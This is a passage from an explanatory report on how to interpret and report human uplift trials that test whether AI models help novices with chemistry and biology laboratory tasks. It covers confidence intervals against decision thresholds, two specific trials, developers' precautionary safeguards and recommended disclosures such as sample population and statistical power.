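When a result isn't statistically significant, it helps to compare the confidence interval with the smallest uplift that would change the decision. If the whole interval lies below that amount, the trial has ruled out an average effect that large among people like its participants. If the interval includes that amount, the trial hasn't shown whether the average effect is that large.

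The same null result can therefore rule out uplift at one threshold but not at a lower one. For the three core laboratory tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for the effect ran from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. A sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses an uplift of 30 points among novices as one sign of elevated concern. The trial rules out a gain that large on these tasks, but not a gain of 5 points, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 11.6%. It also doesn't rule out uplift on other tasks, with newer models or among trained people.

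The trial comparing Beam with Kimi in the *Beam Model Technical Report* supports even less. It was very small. It also had no group working without AI, so it couldn't show whether either model offers uplift to novices. It could only address whether Beam added risk beyond Kimi, which people could already download. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. That score made the averages hard to interpret, and it was also a reason to test more people.

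When a trial is inconclusive, the developer still has to act. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. Anthropic's evidence included a small uplift trial, which was more than any of the other six developers in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) had reported. OpenAI also took a precautionary approach when it classified ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

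This seems a reasonable way to treat weak evidence when the possible harm is very large, although safeguards can also block legitimate research. A larger trial is worth paying for if its result could plausibly change the decision, but no affordable trial can rule out every small effect.

### What a trial report should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* was written mainly for tests of models alone, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. It recommends that researchers state which population they wanted to represent, how they defined terms such as "novice", and how they recruited participants. It also recommends that they describe participants' age, education and experience of chemistry or biology, and consider how a convenience sample may have affected the results. For example, a company that tests its own employees may get people with more technical skill than many attackers.

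The appendix also includes questions about participants' experience with AI, the training they received, the models they used and whether safeguards were active. For model reports in general, the standard calls for developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this before testing. Developers should also predict how performance may improve over the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to release the weights. This forecast helps separate what users can do now from what they could do later.

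If skill affects who gains from AI, readers need more than the average effect. Researchers should publish the spread of scores in each arm, preferably by plotting every participant's score. The Beam report does this, so readers can see how much one person affected the average. Results by pretest level, with an interval for the difference between levels, would show whether the effect on weaker or stronger participants is larger than the average.

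The best performers' results need their own measure of uncertainty. Researchers could decide in advance to compare the 90th-percentile score in each arm. If scores follow a bell curve, estimating that score as precisely as the average takes about three times as many people. The best score in a small trial may also depend heavily on luck, but decision-makers still shouldn't ignore it, because a lucky attacker can do as much harm as a skilled one.

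Researchers should state the smallest effect their study had a good chance of detecting, in the same units as the decision threshold. A figure is more useful than a general warning about low power, such as the one Romero-Severson and colleagues give for their pilot. With 110 people, the median sample in the interviews, a two-arm trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53 SD. If 5% of people succeed without AI, the success rate with AI would have to reach roughly 23% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A developer that would add safeguards at a 10% success rate needs to know this before treating a null result as reassuring.
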